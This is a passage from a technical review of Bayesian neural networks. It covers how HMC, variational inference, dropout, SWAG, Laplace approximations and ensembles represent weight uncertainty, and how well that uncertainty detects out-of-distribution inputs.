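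If the prior sets the size of the random signal, then a narrower prior in the unconstrained directions should reduce it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose such a prior for the first layer, which they call EmpCov:

$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\, a\,C + \epsilon I),$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $a$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A direction in which the inputs vary a lot gets a wide prior, and one in which they never vary gets a variance of only $\epsilon$. In the example with 25 dead pixels, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ would shrink the standard deviation of the random shift from 0.5 to 0.05. The prior uses the inputs but not their labels.

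EmpCov improved accuracy in all cases for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made both competitive with deep ensembles. The gains were largest on noise. On CIFAR-10 it also gave the best log-likelihood and calibration of the BNN variants, though the BNN still did worse than the MAP solution when the corruption changed the contrast.

It helped the convolutional network on MNIST less. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 32.7% to 58.3%, but accuracy on brightness and fog hardly improved. Both of these corruptions add a roughly constant amount to every pixel, which changes a filter's output by that amount times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior that keeps these sums close to zero fixed most of this failure, but it did not help with Gaussian noise.

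Neither prior works in every case. In another test, ten added pixels revealed the class of every training digit but not of the test digits. EmpCov left the convolutional network's accuracy at 64% in this test and lowered the fully connected network's from 90.8% to 87.0%, because it gives a wide prior to any input that varies a lot, including a misleading one.

EmpCov makes the network robust by making every sample ignore dead pixels, but this also removes the disagreement between samples that could help detect OOD inputs when those pixels light up. This is an example of the conflict that D'Angelo and Henning describe between good predictions and high uncertainty away from the data. Ignoring the pixels is right for a legible digit with some noise around the edge, but if the image isn't a digit at all, the samples' disagreement might have been the only sign that the input was OOD.

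Methods that need less computation avoid the problem for much the same reason. In a deep ensemble, the penalty on large weights pushes idle weights towards zero in every member, so these weights have little effect on any member's predictions. Mean-field variational inference cannot represent a posterior in which $w_1 + w_2$ is certain and $w_1 - w_2$ is not. To make the variance of the sum small, it has to make the variance of both weights small, which also reduces the variance of the difference. It does reproduce the prior for the weights attached to a dead pixel, where there is no such trade-off. These methods are more robust than HMC partly because they misrepresent the posterior, so their success under covariate shift is poor evidence that the exact posterior would do as well.

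### Did the chains sample the posterior?

All of the experimental results depend on HMC having run long enough. The standard check is R-hat, a statistic that compares the variance of a quantity pooled across several chains with its average variance within each chain. If all the chains explore the same distribution, the two variances are about equal and R-hat is close to 1. If a weight stays near 5 in one chain and near $-5$ in another, with a variance of 0.01 in each, the pooled variance is about 25 and R-hat is far above 1.

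Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues computed R-hat for the predicted class probabilities on the test set and for the weights. About 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but some had a very large one, so the chains were exploring different regions of weight space. They consider mixing in function space more important because predictions are what people ultimately want from the network.

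A serious objection to that reasoning is that chains could move between regions in the wrong proportions and still give similar predictions. A correct sampler must spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others. If the chains visited small regions too often and large ones too rarely, and if the large regions contain the simpler functions that generalise better, then the sampler rather than the posterior could be causing the poor accuracy under corruption.

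Large R-hats for weights do not prove this by themselves. Chains could settle around copies of one solution that differ only by an exchange of hidden units, and they would then fail the test in weight space but still give correct predictions. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum of the statistics package Stan, Matthew Hoffman, who co-wrote the 2021 study, concedes that such exchanges cannot fully explain the large values. If they did, R-hat for the predictions would have been fine everywhere, and it was not quite. He is not sure that anyone has obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite BNN. Other participants call the cut-off of 1.1 loose, since current advice is 1.01 or 1.05. One points out that weights with no effect pass the test automatically, because they follow the prior in every chain.

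Hoffman pictures the posterior as a shell of finely veined marble. The shell is the thin layer where nearly all draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian prior lie, and the veins are the parameter settings in it that also fit the training data. If the veins run evenly through the shell, each weight's marginal mean and variance are nearly the same as under the prior. As far as he can tell, this is roughly true of the middle layers. A weight can then have almost its full prior variance and still contribute to every prediction, so individual variances are unlikely to indicate the network's epistemic uncertainty.

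The objection may undermine the exact accuracies reported in the case against BNNs under covariate shift, since a better sampler could give different ones. It does not affect Lemma 1, which concerns the true posterior and does not depend on any sampler. The pendulum calculation also shows that idle weights are the easiest to sample. The objection cannot rest on a general failure to generalise, because the sampled network beat the MAP solution on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

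### Checking the chains on unfamiliar inputs

The published R-hats for predictions can also miss sampling failures that matter for OOD detection, because they are computed on ordinary test images, which share the training set's dead pixels and linear dependencies. For example, a faulty sampler might always give a dead pixel's weight the value $v = 0.1$ in its first chain and $v = -0.1$ in its second. The two chains would make identical predictions on every ordinary test image, so R-hat would not detect the fault. But they would disagree on an image where that pixel is bright, and neither chain alone would show any uncertainty about the pixel's effect.

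Good mixing on familiar inputs therefore establishes little about unfamiliar ones, where predictions may depend on combinations of weights that don't affect predictions on ordinary test images. The preference for function space is reasonable, but the check should also cover the function's values away from the data. Computing R-hat for predictions on the OOD images as well would do this directly and needs no new samples. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that accuracies on corrupted digits were stable between 100 and 1,200 samples. This is mildly reassuring, but the accuracies are averages over many images, and their stability cannot show whether separate chains would agree. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of HMC, warns that systematic bias can persist even when the usual diagnostics look satisfactory. It recommends repeated experiments on simulated data to detect such bias,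 which would take a great deal of computation for a network of this size.

### Sampling studies since 2025

*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also found, in smaller networks, that diagnostics were reasonably good for outputs but generally weaker for weights. Adjustments that improved mixing in weight space did not appreciably change the predictions, which favours the 2021 study's view, at least for ordinary regression data.

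*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) started four chains from four different MAP solutions. NUTS, a version of HMC that chooses its own rolling time, converged on both the small and the medium network. On the medium network, a rival sampler reached an R-hat of at most 1.04 but produced the equivalent of only 70 to 170 independent samples, and the paper does not claim that it fully converged. This standard is stricter than the cut-off of 1.1, but the quantities checked were again the noise level and the error on ordinary test data. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) checked the weights themselves, in networks where only some weights have a distribution, and found R-hat between 1.0 and 1.1 for 95–99% of them. Idle weights would contribute to this high share.

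On larger networks, researchers have mostly replaced exact HMC with samplers that need less computation. In *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) report that samplers which estimate the gradient from small batches of data often produce samples that are too alike, which affects their uncertainty estimates. They write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which makes the samples more diverse without extra chains. They also report better robustness on OOD images.

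Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling takes about as long as ordinary training once each chain has a good starting point. They recommend running many chains in parallel and usually dropping HMC's accept-or-reject step. They argue that this step rejects too many moves in high dimensions, and that omitting it causes less error than poor starting points or too few samples. In one result they survey, sampling a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for a deep ensemble. They acknowledge that in high dimensions each chain stays in a local region. The new samplers therefore make larger networks practical to sample, but lack the guarantee that made HMC a reference for the exact posterior. Most of the surveyed results measure accuracy and calibration on familiar data, and the only OOD detection result is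 for a language model.

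## Controlled tests of cheaper approximations to the posterior

HMC takes too much computation for most users, so they use a faster method to approximate the distribution over weights. The spread of that approximation depends partly on the data and partly on the method. Researchers can separate these two influences on small problems where the exact answer is known.

### What sets the spread in each method

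A linear model with two weights, $f(x; w) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, has unit prior and noise variances and is trained on ten points, each at $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. The two inputs are always equal in training, as neighbouring pixels might be, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. The exact posterior is therefore confident at $(1, 1)$ and uncertain at $(1, -1)$, where the inputs differ.

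| Distribution over the weights | Total variance $V$ | Variance at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.05 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Best factorised Gaussian by variational inference | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Exact variances with the covariances dropped | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Mean-field variational inference, the method behind Bayes by Backprop, chooses $q$, its product of independent Gaussians, to maximise

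$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w) \,\Vert\, p(w)\big],$$

a quantity called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. This is the same as minimising the divergence of $q$ from the posterior, which penalises $q$ heavily for covering weights that the posterior rules out and only lightly for omitting weights that it allows. Each fitted variance is then the variance the weight would have if the other were held fixed, here 1/11. The result is too wide at the familiar input and eleven times too narrow at the unfamiliar one. More importantly, it is the same for both. With independent weights the variance is $\sum_j x_j^2\, \mathrm{Var}(w_j)$, which does not change when a coordinate changes sign, so no choice of variances can separate these two inputs.

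The last row has exactly the right $V$ but still cannot separate them. Fitting a factorised Gaussian to perfect posterior samples gives this approximation.

The Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix is exact in this example because the log posterior is quadratic. In a network, the prior variance and the curvature at the MAP solution set the approximation's width. Its sampled predictions usually vary far too much, even at the training points, for the reasons that Immer and Roy and their colleagues found. Inverting the full matrix also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Dropping the covariances makes the inversion fast, but MacKay warned in 1992 that this was "no good" because of the strong correlations between weights.

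Monte Carlo dropout trains a network while randomly switching off units, and keeps switching them off at prediction time. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpreted the resulting random networks as draws from an approximate posterior. If a unit drops out with probability $p$, an outgoing weight whose trained value is $W$ becomes 0 with probability $p$ and stays at $W$ otherwise. Its variance is

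$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = p(1 - p)\,W^2.$$

With $p = 0.05$, a weight of 2 has a variance of 0.19 and a weight of 0.1 has a variance of 0.0005. Because the user chooses $p$, a weight's variance reflects only its size. A large weight that the data determine precisely gets a high variance, and an unused weight that regularisation has pushed to zero gets none, whereas the exact posterior would give the first a low variance and the second a high one.

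SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits a Gaussian to the weight settings that training passes through in its late steps. The step size matters here as much as the data. Suppose one weight moves on a loss with curvature $h$, the gradients carry noise of variance $c$ from the random choice of training batches, and the learning rate is $\epsilon$. The weight then settles into fluctuations with variance

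$$\frac{\epsilon\, c}{h\,(2 - \epsilon h)}.$$

For $h = c = 1$ this is 0.053 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.111 at a learning rate of 0.2, so doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the variance on the same data. SWAG can therefore overestimate or underestimate the variance of weights that the data constrain. It always underestimates the variance of a dead pixel's weight, because the data gradient for that weight is exactly zero in every batch. The weight never fluctuates during training, whereas its exact posterior is as wide as the prior.

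### The gap between two clusters

An input can be unfamiliar even when it lies between regions of training data. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether several approximations became more uncertain in the gap between two clusters of noisy points from a sine wave. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units. HMC and the linearised Laplace approximation gave low uncertainty at the clusters and high uncertainty in the gap. Mean-field inference gave error bars of about the same size in both places. The error bars from variational inference with a full covariance matrix widened in the gap, though they were slightly underconfident at the data. Those from the sampled Laplace approximation were so wide that they would have filled the plot.

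Correlations explain the difference. Consider a network with three hidden units,

$$f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) + w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + w_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1),$$

and data only at $x \leq -1$ and $x \geq 1$. If the uncertain part of the weights is $(1, -2, 1)$ times a single standard Gaussian number, the sampled functions differ by a tent of random height. The variance is 1 at $x = 0$ and zero at every training point. If the three weights have the same variances, 1, 4 and 1, but are independent, the variance is still 1 at $x = 0$ but rises to 8 at $x = 1$. To fit the data there, training has to shrink the variances of $w_1$ and $w_2$, and with them goes the uncertainty in the gap.

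A year later, in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues turned this into two theorems about fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

- **Factorised Gaussian.** Let $r$ lie on the line segment between $p$ and $q$. Suppose either that the segment contains the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both ends, or that the segment crosses the plane $x_d = 0$ at a right angle, for some coordinate $d$, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both ends. Then $\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \leq \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$.
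- **Monte Carlo dropout.** If dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs, $\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]$ is a convex function of $x$. On any segment, the variance can therefore never exceed the larger of its values at the two ends.

In the dropout proof, the first-layer weights are fixed and the output weights are independent, so the variance is $\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$, where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$ and $b$ is the output bias. Each squared term is convex, so their sum is too. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and let the variance rise in the middle. For a factorised Gaussian, the first-layer weights are also random, which adds a term that need not be convex and weakens the bound to a sum.

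Both theorems hold however the network is trained, so a better optimiser or another prior cannot help. If the variance is close to zero at two clusters that satisfy the conditions, it is close to zero between them. The problem also appears outside the seemingly restrictive conditions on the factorised Gaussian. In their *Supplement*, the same researchers drew lines between random clusters in five dimensions, where the theorem does not apply, and both methods still missed the extra uncertainty in the gap. Dropping out the inputs as well removes the convexity but leaves a similar limit at the origin, where the variance cannot exceed its largest value on any set of points surrounding the origin.

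These results would not count against the approximations if the exact posterior behaved the same way. Exact Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs, for example, also has a convex variance. To check this, Foong and colleagues ran HMC and the matching infinitely wide network on two clusters of data in the plane. The two methods gave almost indistinguishable results, and both were much more uncertain in the gap than at the data. Their standard deviations reached about 9 and 10 over the plotted square, compared with 1.2 for dropout and 0.4 for mean-field inference.

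Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this failure, because randomly chosen test points lie among the training points. Foong and colleagues had already built a test for it in 2019 from standard regression data sets. They sorted each set by one input variable, held out the middle third for testing and repeated this for every variable. On three of the sets, even the MAP solution remained competitive with the Bayesian methods. On two others, energy and naval, the MAP solution and mean-field inference both failed badly. The MAP solution's average log-likelihood there was dozens or hundreds of nats below that of linearised Laplace. A deficit of 100 nats means the density given to the correct value is lower by a factor of $e^{100}$. Linearised Laplace was the only method that both did well on the random splits and avoided such failures on the gaps. But it had trouble with ReLU units, so its results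 come from networks with smooth tanh units.

### Whether depth makes up for missing correlations

A second hidden layer removes this restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that for any continuous function $g$, any continuous non-negative function $h$ and any positive tolerance, some two-hidden-layer ReLU network with a factorised Gaussian over its weights has a mean within that tolerance of $g$ and a variance within it of $h$ on a closed, bounded region. The same holds for dropout at any rate between 0 and 1, provided the inputs are not dropped.

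In their construction for the factorised Gaussian, one unit in the second hidden layer computes the mean, up to a constant, and another computes $\sqrt{h(x)}$. The output weight on the second unit has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other weights have almost no variance, so the output has variance $h(x)$ at every input.

This is also a counterexample to the claim across posteriors. $V$ is about 1 whatever $h$ is, so two such networks can have the same parameter variance while one is very uncertain on unfamiliar inputs and the other is barely uncertain. The almost fixed weights below the uncertain weight determine where the network is uncertain.

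Training does not seem to find these solutions. Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers on the two clusters in the plane. They compared each approximation's standard deviation with that of the exact infinitely wide network at 300 points along the line between the clusters. At every depth, both approximations were often overconfident in the gap, with standard deviations about ten times too small, and somewhat underconfident at the data.

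The *Supplement* also describes training a two-layer network from a better starting point, by first fitting its mean and variance directly to those of the reference and then moving gradually to the usual objective. By the end of training, the extra uncertainty in the gap had disappeared. A poor starting point therefore cannot fully explain the missing uncertainty, and the objective is at least partly responsible.

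The practical drawback appeared in active learning, where a model selects which data to label next. On the naval dataset, which has 14 input variables, each model started with five labelled points and acquired 50 more labels one at a time, each for the point with the highest predictive variance. The table compares the resulting test error with that of random selection. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

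| Method | One hidden layer: chosen / random | Three hidden layers: chosen / random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact infinitely wide network | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.15 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.28 |
| Dropout | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.43 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by mean-field inference did six times worse than choosing them at random. Its uncertainty was lowest for clusters near the origin that had no labelled points, and highest for distant clusters that had been sampled heavily. For those clusters, the claim that uncertainty is higher on inputs unlike the training data was false under the approximation, although it held for exact inference in the infinitely wide network. The approximations did less badly in deeper networks, but their results stayed far short of the threefold gain from exact inference.

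Farquhar, Smith and Gal take a more favourable view of factorised posteriors in *Liberty or Depth* (2020), arguing that a deep network can create correlations by multiplying independent weights. In the two-weight model from the start of this section, let $w_1 = a\,b_1$ and $w_2 = a\,b_2$ with $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = -1$ and only $a$ random, with variance 1. The products are perfectly anticorrelated. They contribute 0 to the variance at $(1, 1)$ and 4 at $(1, -1)$, a contrast that two independent weights could not produce.

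Farquhar and colleagues show that three layers of independent weights in a linear network can give every pair of entries in the overall weight matrix non-zero covariance. The result also holds locally for networks with leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small part of a negative signal. They also prove that a network with two hidden layers and a factorised posterior can match the exact predictive distribution arbitrarily closely, given enough width and some continuity conditions, which is a stronger result than the one for means and variances. But they caution that the matching solution may have a poor ELBO, so variational inference may not select it.

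Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by running HMC on a two-dimensional classification problem with networks of about 1,000 weights. They fitted two Gaussians to one mode of the samples, one with covariances and one without. Leaving out the covariances made the approximation much worse in shallow networks and had much less effect in deep ones. But the chains started from a mean-field solution, which may have favoured modes that suit a factorised Gaussian, and the paper describes the samples from the deepest networks as less reliable.

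For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Farquhar and colleagues compare published results for SWAG with and without covariances:

| Network and covariance | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161, diagonal | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161, low-rank | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152, diagonal | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152, low-rank | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

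They describe the diagonal version as marginally worse in log-likelihood and calibration. The difference in log-likelihood is marginal, but the diagonal version's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is about twice as large. In another comparison, between two different variational methods, the factorised one did slightly better on all three measures.

The two groups' theorems do not conflict, as Farquhar and colleagues note, but the groups disagree about what to measure. Farquhar and colleagues judge an approximation mostly by its predictions on ordinary test data, where covariances may well matter little in a large network. Foong and colleagues compare it with the exact posterior away from the data, on small problems where they can compute a reference. OOD detection depends on behaviour away from the data, so the evidence from small networks is more relevant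 to the hypothesis, even though these networks are less realistic.

It is uncertain how far the gap result extends to images. Foong and colleagues concede that few inputs lie between others when there are many dimensions. Their bound for factorised Gaussians also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows, because for a point inside a box centred on the origin it adds up the variances at all the corners, and a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners.

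The universality results of both groups need wide layers, but *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, 2022) shows that mean-field inference entirely fails to model the data in very wide, fully connected regression networks with odd activation functions such as tanh. ReLU is not odd, so this result does not directly cover the networks above, but it does show that a larger family of possible posteriors need not lead to a better posterior after training.

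### Dropout and the amount of data

An exact posterior normally narrows as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the dropout approximation may not. If training minimises an average loss over the data plus a fixed penalty, duplicating every example, even a thousand times, leaves the average unchanged, so the optimal weights stay the same. Because the dropout rate is fixed, the spread of the approximate posterior also stays the same, for any architecture and any loss.

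Duplicated data are an artificial case, so they also work through the simplest possible estimation problem. A linear network adds up $d$ units to estimate the mean of some numbers, and each unit drops out with probability $p$. If the average prediction is $\mu$, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \mu \sqrt{\frac{p}{d\,(1 - p)}}.$$

The number of observations does not appear. For ten units, a dropout rate of 0.1 and an average prediction of 10, the comparison with an exact posterior (noise variance 1 and a very wide prior) looks like this:

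| Observations | Standard deviation, dropout | Standard deviation, exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 1.05 | 0.003 |

However, the dropout spread does change in response to changes that carry no information. Adding 90 to every observation raises the spread to 10.5, because the spread is proportional to the mean. Using 1,000 units instead of ten reduces it to a tenth.

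Defenders of dropout can reply that the penalty on large weights should shrink as the data set grows. As Foong and colleagues note, Gal's interpretation of dropout as variational inference requires this when the prior is fixed. The objective then changes when the data double. This does not help in the linear example, where the penalty cancels out of the ratio $\sigma/\mu$. A network with hidden layers has more freedom to rearrange its weights, but when Foong and colleagues set the penalty by Gal's rule in the active-learning experiment, dropout alone still failed to reduce its uncertainty around clusters it had sampled heavily. It kept selecting points close to those already labelled.

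A better reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data, as the variant concrete dropout does. In the linear example, matching the exact posterior would require $p/(1-p) = 0.1/n$ after $n$ observations, and a learned rate could in principle shrink as needed as $n$ grows. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation but note that nothing guarantees how fast it converges or how large its error is.

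The practical case for dropout is that it works well enough on many tasks. Gal and Ghahramani reported considerably higher log-likelihoods and lower errors than earlier methods, and also used dropout's uncertainty in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Later results in reinforcement learning were poor. Osband and colleagues tuned dropout on problems that require long sequences of exploratory actions, but it still did not scale to the larger versions. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) reports that adding dropout to a standard game-playing agent made it worse on all four Atari games tested, and sometimes worse than random play.

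However, exploration is a harsher test than OOD detection. An agent has to stop exploring once it knows enough, so its uncertainty needs the right magnitude as well as the right ranking, whereas AUROC depends only on the ranking. Osband's criticism therefore weakens the claim across posteriors more than the claim across inputs. The convexity theorem challenges dropout as a detector more directly, at least for networks with one hidden layer.

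Osband and colleagues also offer an alternative that takes little compute and whose spread does depend on the data. They train an ensemble in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one, fitted to slightly perturbed labels. The trainable part learns to cancel the random part wherever there are data, and elsewhere the random parts make the members' predictions differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise and a suitable penalty, each member is an exact draw from the posterior, so even the weight of a dead pixel has its full prior variance, unlike in an ordinary deep ensemble.

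### Changing the variance by hand

Tempering changes parameter variance directly, so it makes a useful experiment on the hypothesis. A temperature $T$ below 1 sharpens the posterior, and there are two ways to apply it:

$$p_T(w) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\big]^{1/T} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_T(w) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w).$$

The left-hand version is the cold posterior from the HMC experiments. The right-hand version sharpens only the likelihood. In variational inference it amounts to multiplying the KL term in the ELBO by $T$. Their effects in the two-weight model differ considerably:

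| Posterior | Total variance $V$ | Variance at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, −1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, $T = 1$ | 1.05 | 0.095 | 2 | 21 |
| Everything tempered, $T = 0.1$ | 0.105 | 0.0095 | 0.2 | 21 |
| Likelihood tempered, $T = 0.1$ | 1.005 | 0.010 | 2 | 201 |

Tempering both the likelihood and the prior divides the variance by ten at every input. In any linear model, this leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, so the AUROC of the variance stays the same. Tempering only the likelihood hardly changes $V$ but makes the contrast between the two inputs almost ten times as large, because the prior still determines the variance in the direction that the data don't constrain. This assumes a posterior with covariances. With a factorised Gaussian, tempering only the likelihood lowers the variance equally at both inputs, so there is still no contrast.

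Tempering the whole posterior makes stated confidence less reliable. In the earlier example of a classifier far from its training data, where the logit's mean was twice its standard deviation, the probit formula gave a limiting confidence of 96%. With $T = 0.1$ the same formula gives 99.996%, so tempering removes most of the protection against overconfidence. Accuracy under corruption need not fall too, since the cold posteriors in the HMC experiments left it about the same on average.

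The architecture, prior and training data were the same in all of these examples, but $V$ was 1.05 for the exact posterior, 0.18 for variational inference and 0.105 for a cold posterior. For dropout and SWAG, the dropout rate or learning rate would have determined $V$. In every case, the data did not determine the difference between the two weights. Comparing $V$ between models therefore cannot show how much the data left undetermined unless the models use the same approximation with the same settings. Even that is not enough for dropout at a fixed rate, because its spread may not change with more data.

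## Direct measurements of spread in the weights

Several research groups have measured how much the weights of trained networks vary and compared this with the networks' behavior. Their results are mainly relevant to the claim across weights and the claim across posteriors.

### Pruning by signal-to-noise ratio

Blundell and colleagues pruned their digit classifier by the ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$, which they called the signal-to-noise ratio. The network had two hidden layers of 1,200 units, and they removed up to 98% of its weights.

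| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 million | 1.24% |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.24% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% |

Removing 98% of the weights caused only 15 more errors on the 10,000 test digits. The ratios formed two peaks, with about 75% of the weights in the lower one. Some of this redundancy comes from the prior, which Blundell and colleagues designed to hold many weights close to zero.

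Variational training lets $\sigma$ grow until the sampled values worsen the fit. A large $\sigma$ relative to $\mu$ therefore means the weight matters little on the training distribution, which is different from uncertainty about a given input. The weight on a dead pixel should have a mean of about zero and a $|\mu|/\sigma$ close to zero, so it would be among the first pruned. Pruning it would leave the error on ordinary digits unchanged but, like the EmpCov prior, would remove the disagreement between sampled networks that could have flagged an image in which that pixel is bright.

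*Weight Pruning and Uncertainty in Radio Galaxy Classification* (2021) measured uncertainty after pruning by the same ratio. Predictive uncertainty and its aleatoric part rose, while the epistemic part narrowed slightly. Epistemic uncertainty should have fallen much more if the deleted weights had been its main source. Those weights might still contribute more to it on images unlike the training galaxies.

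Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the variance of a weight, and even for pruning it is unclear whether high variance is a reason to delete a weight or to keep it. *Bootstrap Your Own Variance* (2023) interprets high posterior variance as a lack of confidence in the weight's value. It prunes by the signal-to-noise ratio instead of the variance, because rescaling weights can leave a network's performance unchanged, and reports better results than deleting the smallest weights. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) proposes a "signal-plus-robustness" rule, which favours keeping weights with a wide spread because the network tolerates changes to them. In the paper's tests on 10,000 posterior samples from networks trained with dropout, this rule outperformed the signal-to-noise ratio.

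### Distance between weights and disagreement in predictions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, used two measures to compare pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The first, in weight space, was cosine similarity, which is 1 for weight vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The second, in function space, was the number of images that the two networks labelled differently. Networks saved at different times during one training run were similar by both measures. Networks trained from different random starts had almost perpendicular weights and disagreed much more often.

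Because of the permutation symmetry, perpendicular weights alone are weak evidence that separate training runs find different functions. The differences in the runs' predictions show that they do.

Fort and colleagues sampled networks near a single trained one by moving in random directions, by dropout, and from two Gaussians fitted to the late steps of training. The samples could be relatively far from the original weights and still make similar predictions, so distance in weight space was a poor predictor of disagreement. They then drew five networks with each method and measured how far the networks' predictions on images of house numbers diverged from their mean prediction. This divergence equals the mutual information up to a constant factor.

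| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| One training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with the five main correlated directions | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

Comparing the two Gaussians helps test the claim across posteriors. Both describe the same stretch of training, but the correlated one keeps only five directions of variation. If it keeps those directions at their natural scale, its total variance $V$ cannot exceed the independent one's. Yet its samples disagreed two and a half times as much as the independent one's did. A likely reason is that independent noise mostly moves the weights in directions that barely affect the output.

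Two networks can also disagree because one has become less accurate. Suppose there are ten classes, and one network is 90% accurate and the other 80%. If the second network is the first with some predicted labels changed at random, a formula from Fort and colleagues gives disagreement on 11% of the images. If the two networks make their errors independently, they disagree on 28%. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted disagreement against accuracy. At a given accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than samples taken around one solution, and the gap widened on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

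They also built curved paths through weight space that join two separately trained networks and keep the loss low throughout. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along a path, but the predictions changed. A large move in weight space that preserves the fit can therefore change the function a lot or hardly at all, depending on the direction.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, examined an ensemble whose members have almost no spread. BatchEnsemble stores one shared matrix $W$ per layer and gives member $i$ the weights

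$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $r_i$ and $s_i$ are short learned vectors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need about 1.008 million numbers instead of 4 million. In a small network trained on MNIST digits, the members' weights had a cosine similarity of about 1, and their predictions almost never differed. Zamyatin and colleagues also trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers:

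| Method | Divergence, CIFAR-10 | Divergence, house numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | none | none | 0.893 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Dropout | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

The deep ensemble has by far the most disagreement and the best detection, which is consistent with the claim across posteriors. But the dropout networks disagree twelve times as much as BatchEnsemble's members on house numbers and detect them no better. Even BatchEnsemble's members, which are nearly identical, disagree about five times as much on house numbers as on familiar photographs, so the claim across inputs holds for them on average. The AUROC is only indirect evidence about disagreement, because a single network also has one, so the score must use something other than disagreement. Zamyatin and colleagues note that the original BatchEnsemble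 results came from larger networks trained for much longer, whose members might differ more.

### Adding local spread to a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble represents a posterior with spread between its members but none around each one. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding spread around each member helps. They trained each model 30 times, on photographs, sentences or molecules, and combined the trained networks into ensembles of up to 20 members. They then placed a distribution around each member, using SWAG, a Laplace approximation of the last layer, or a more flexible version of that approximation.

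They ranked five methods from 1 (best) to 5 by the log-likelihood of familiar test data. The average ranks of three of them were:

| Local spread | 1 member | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

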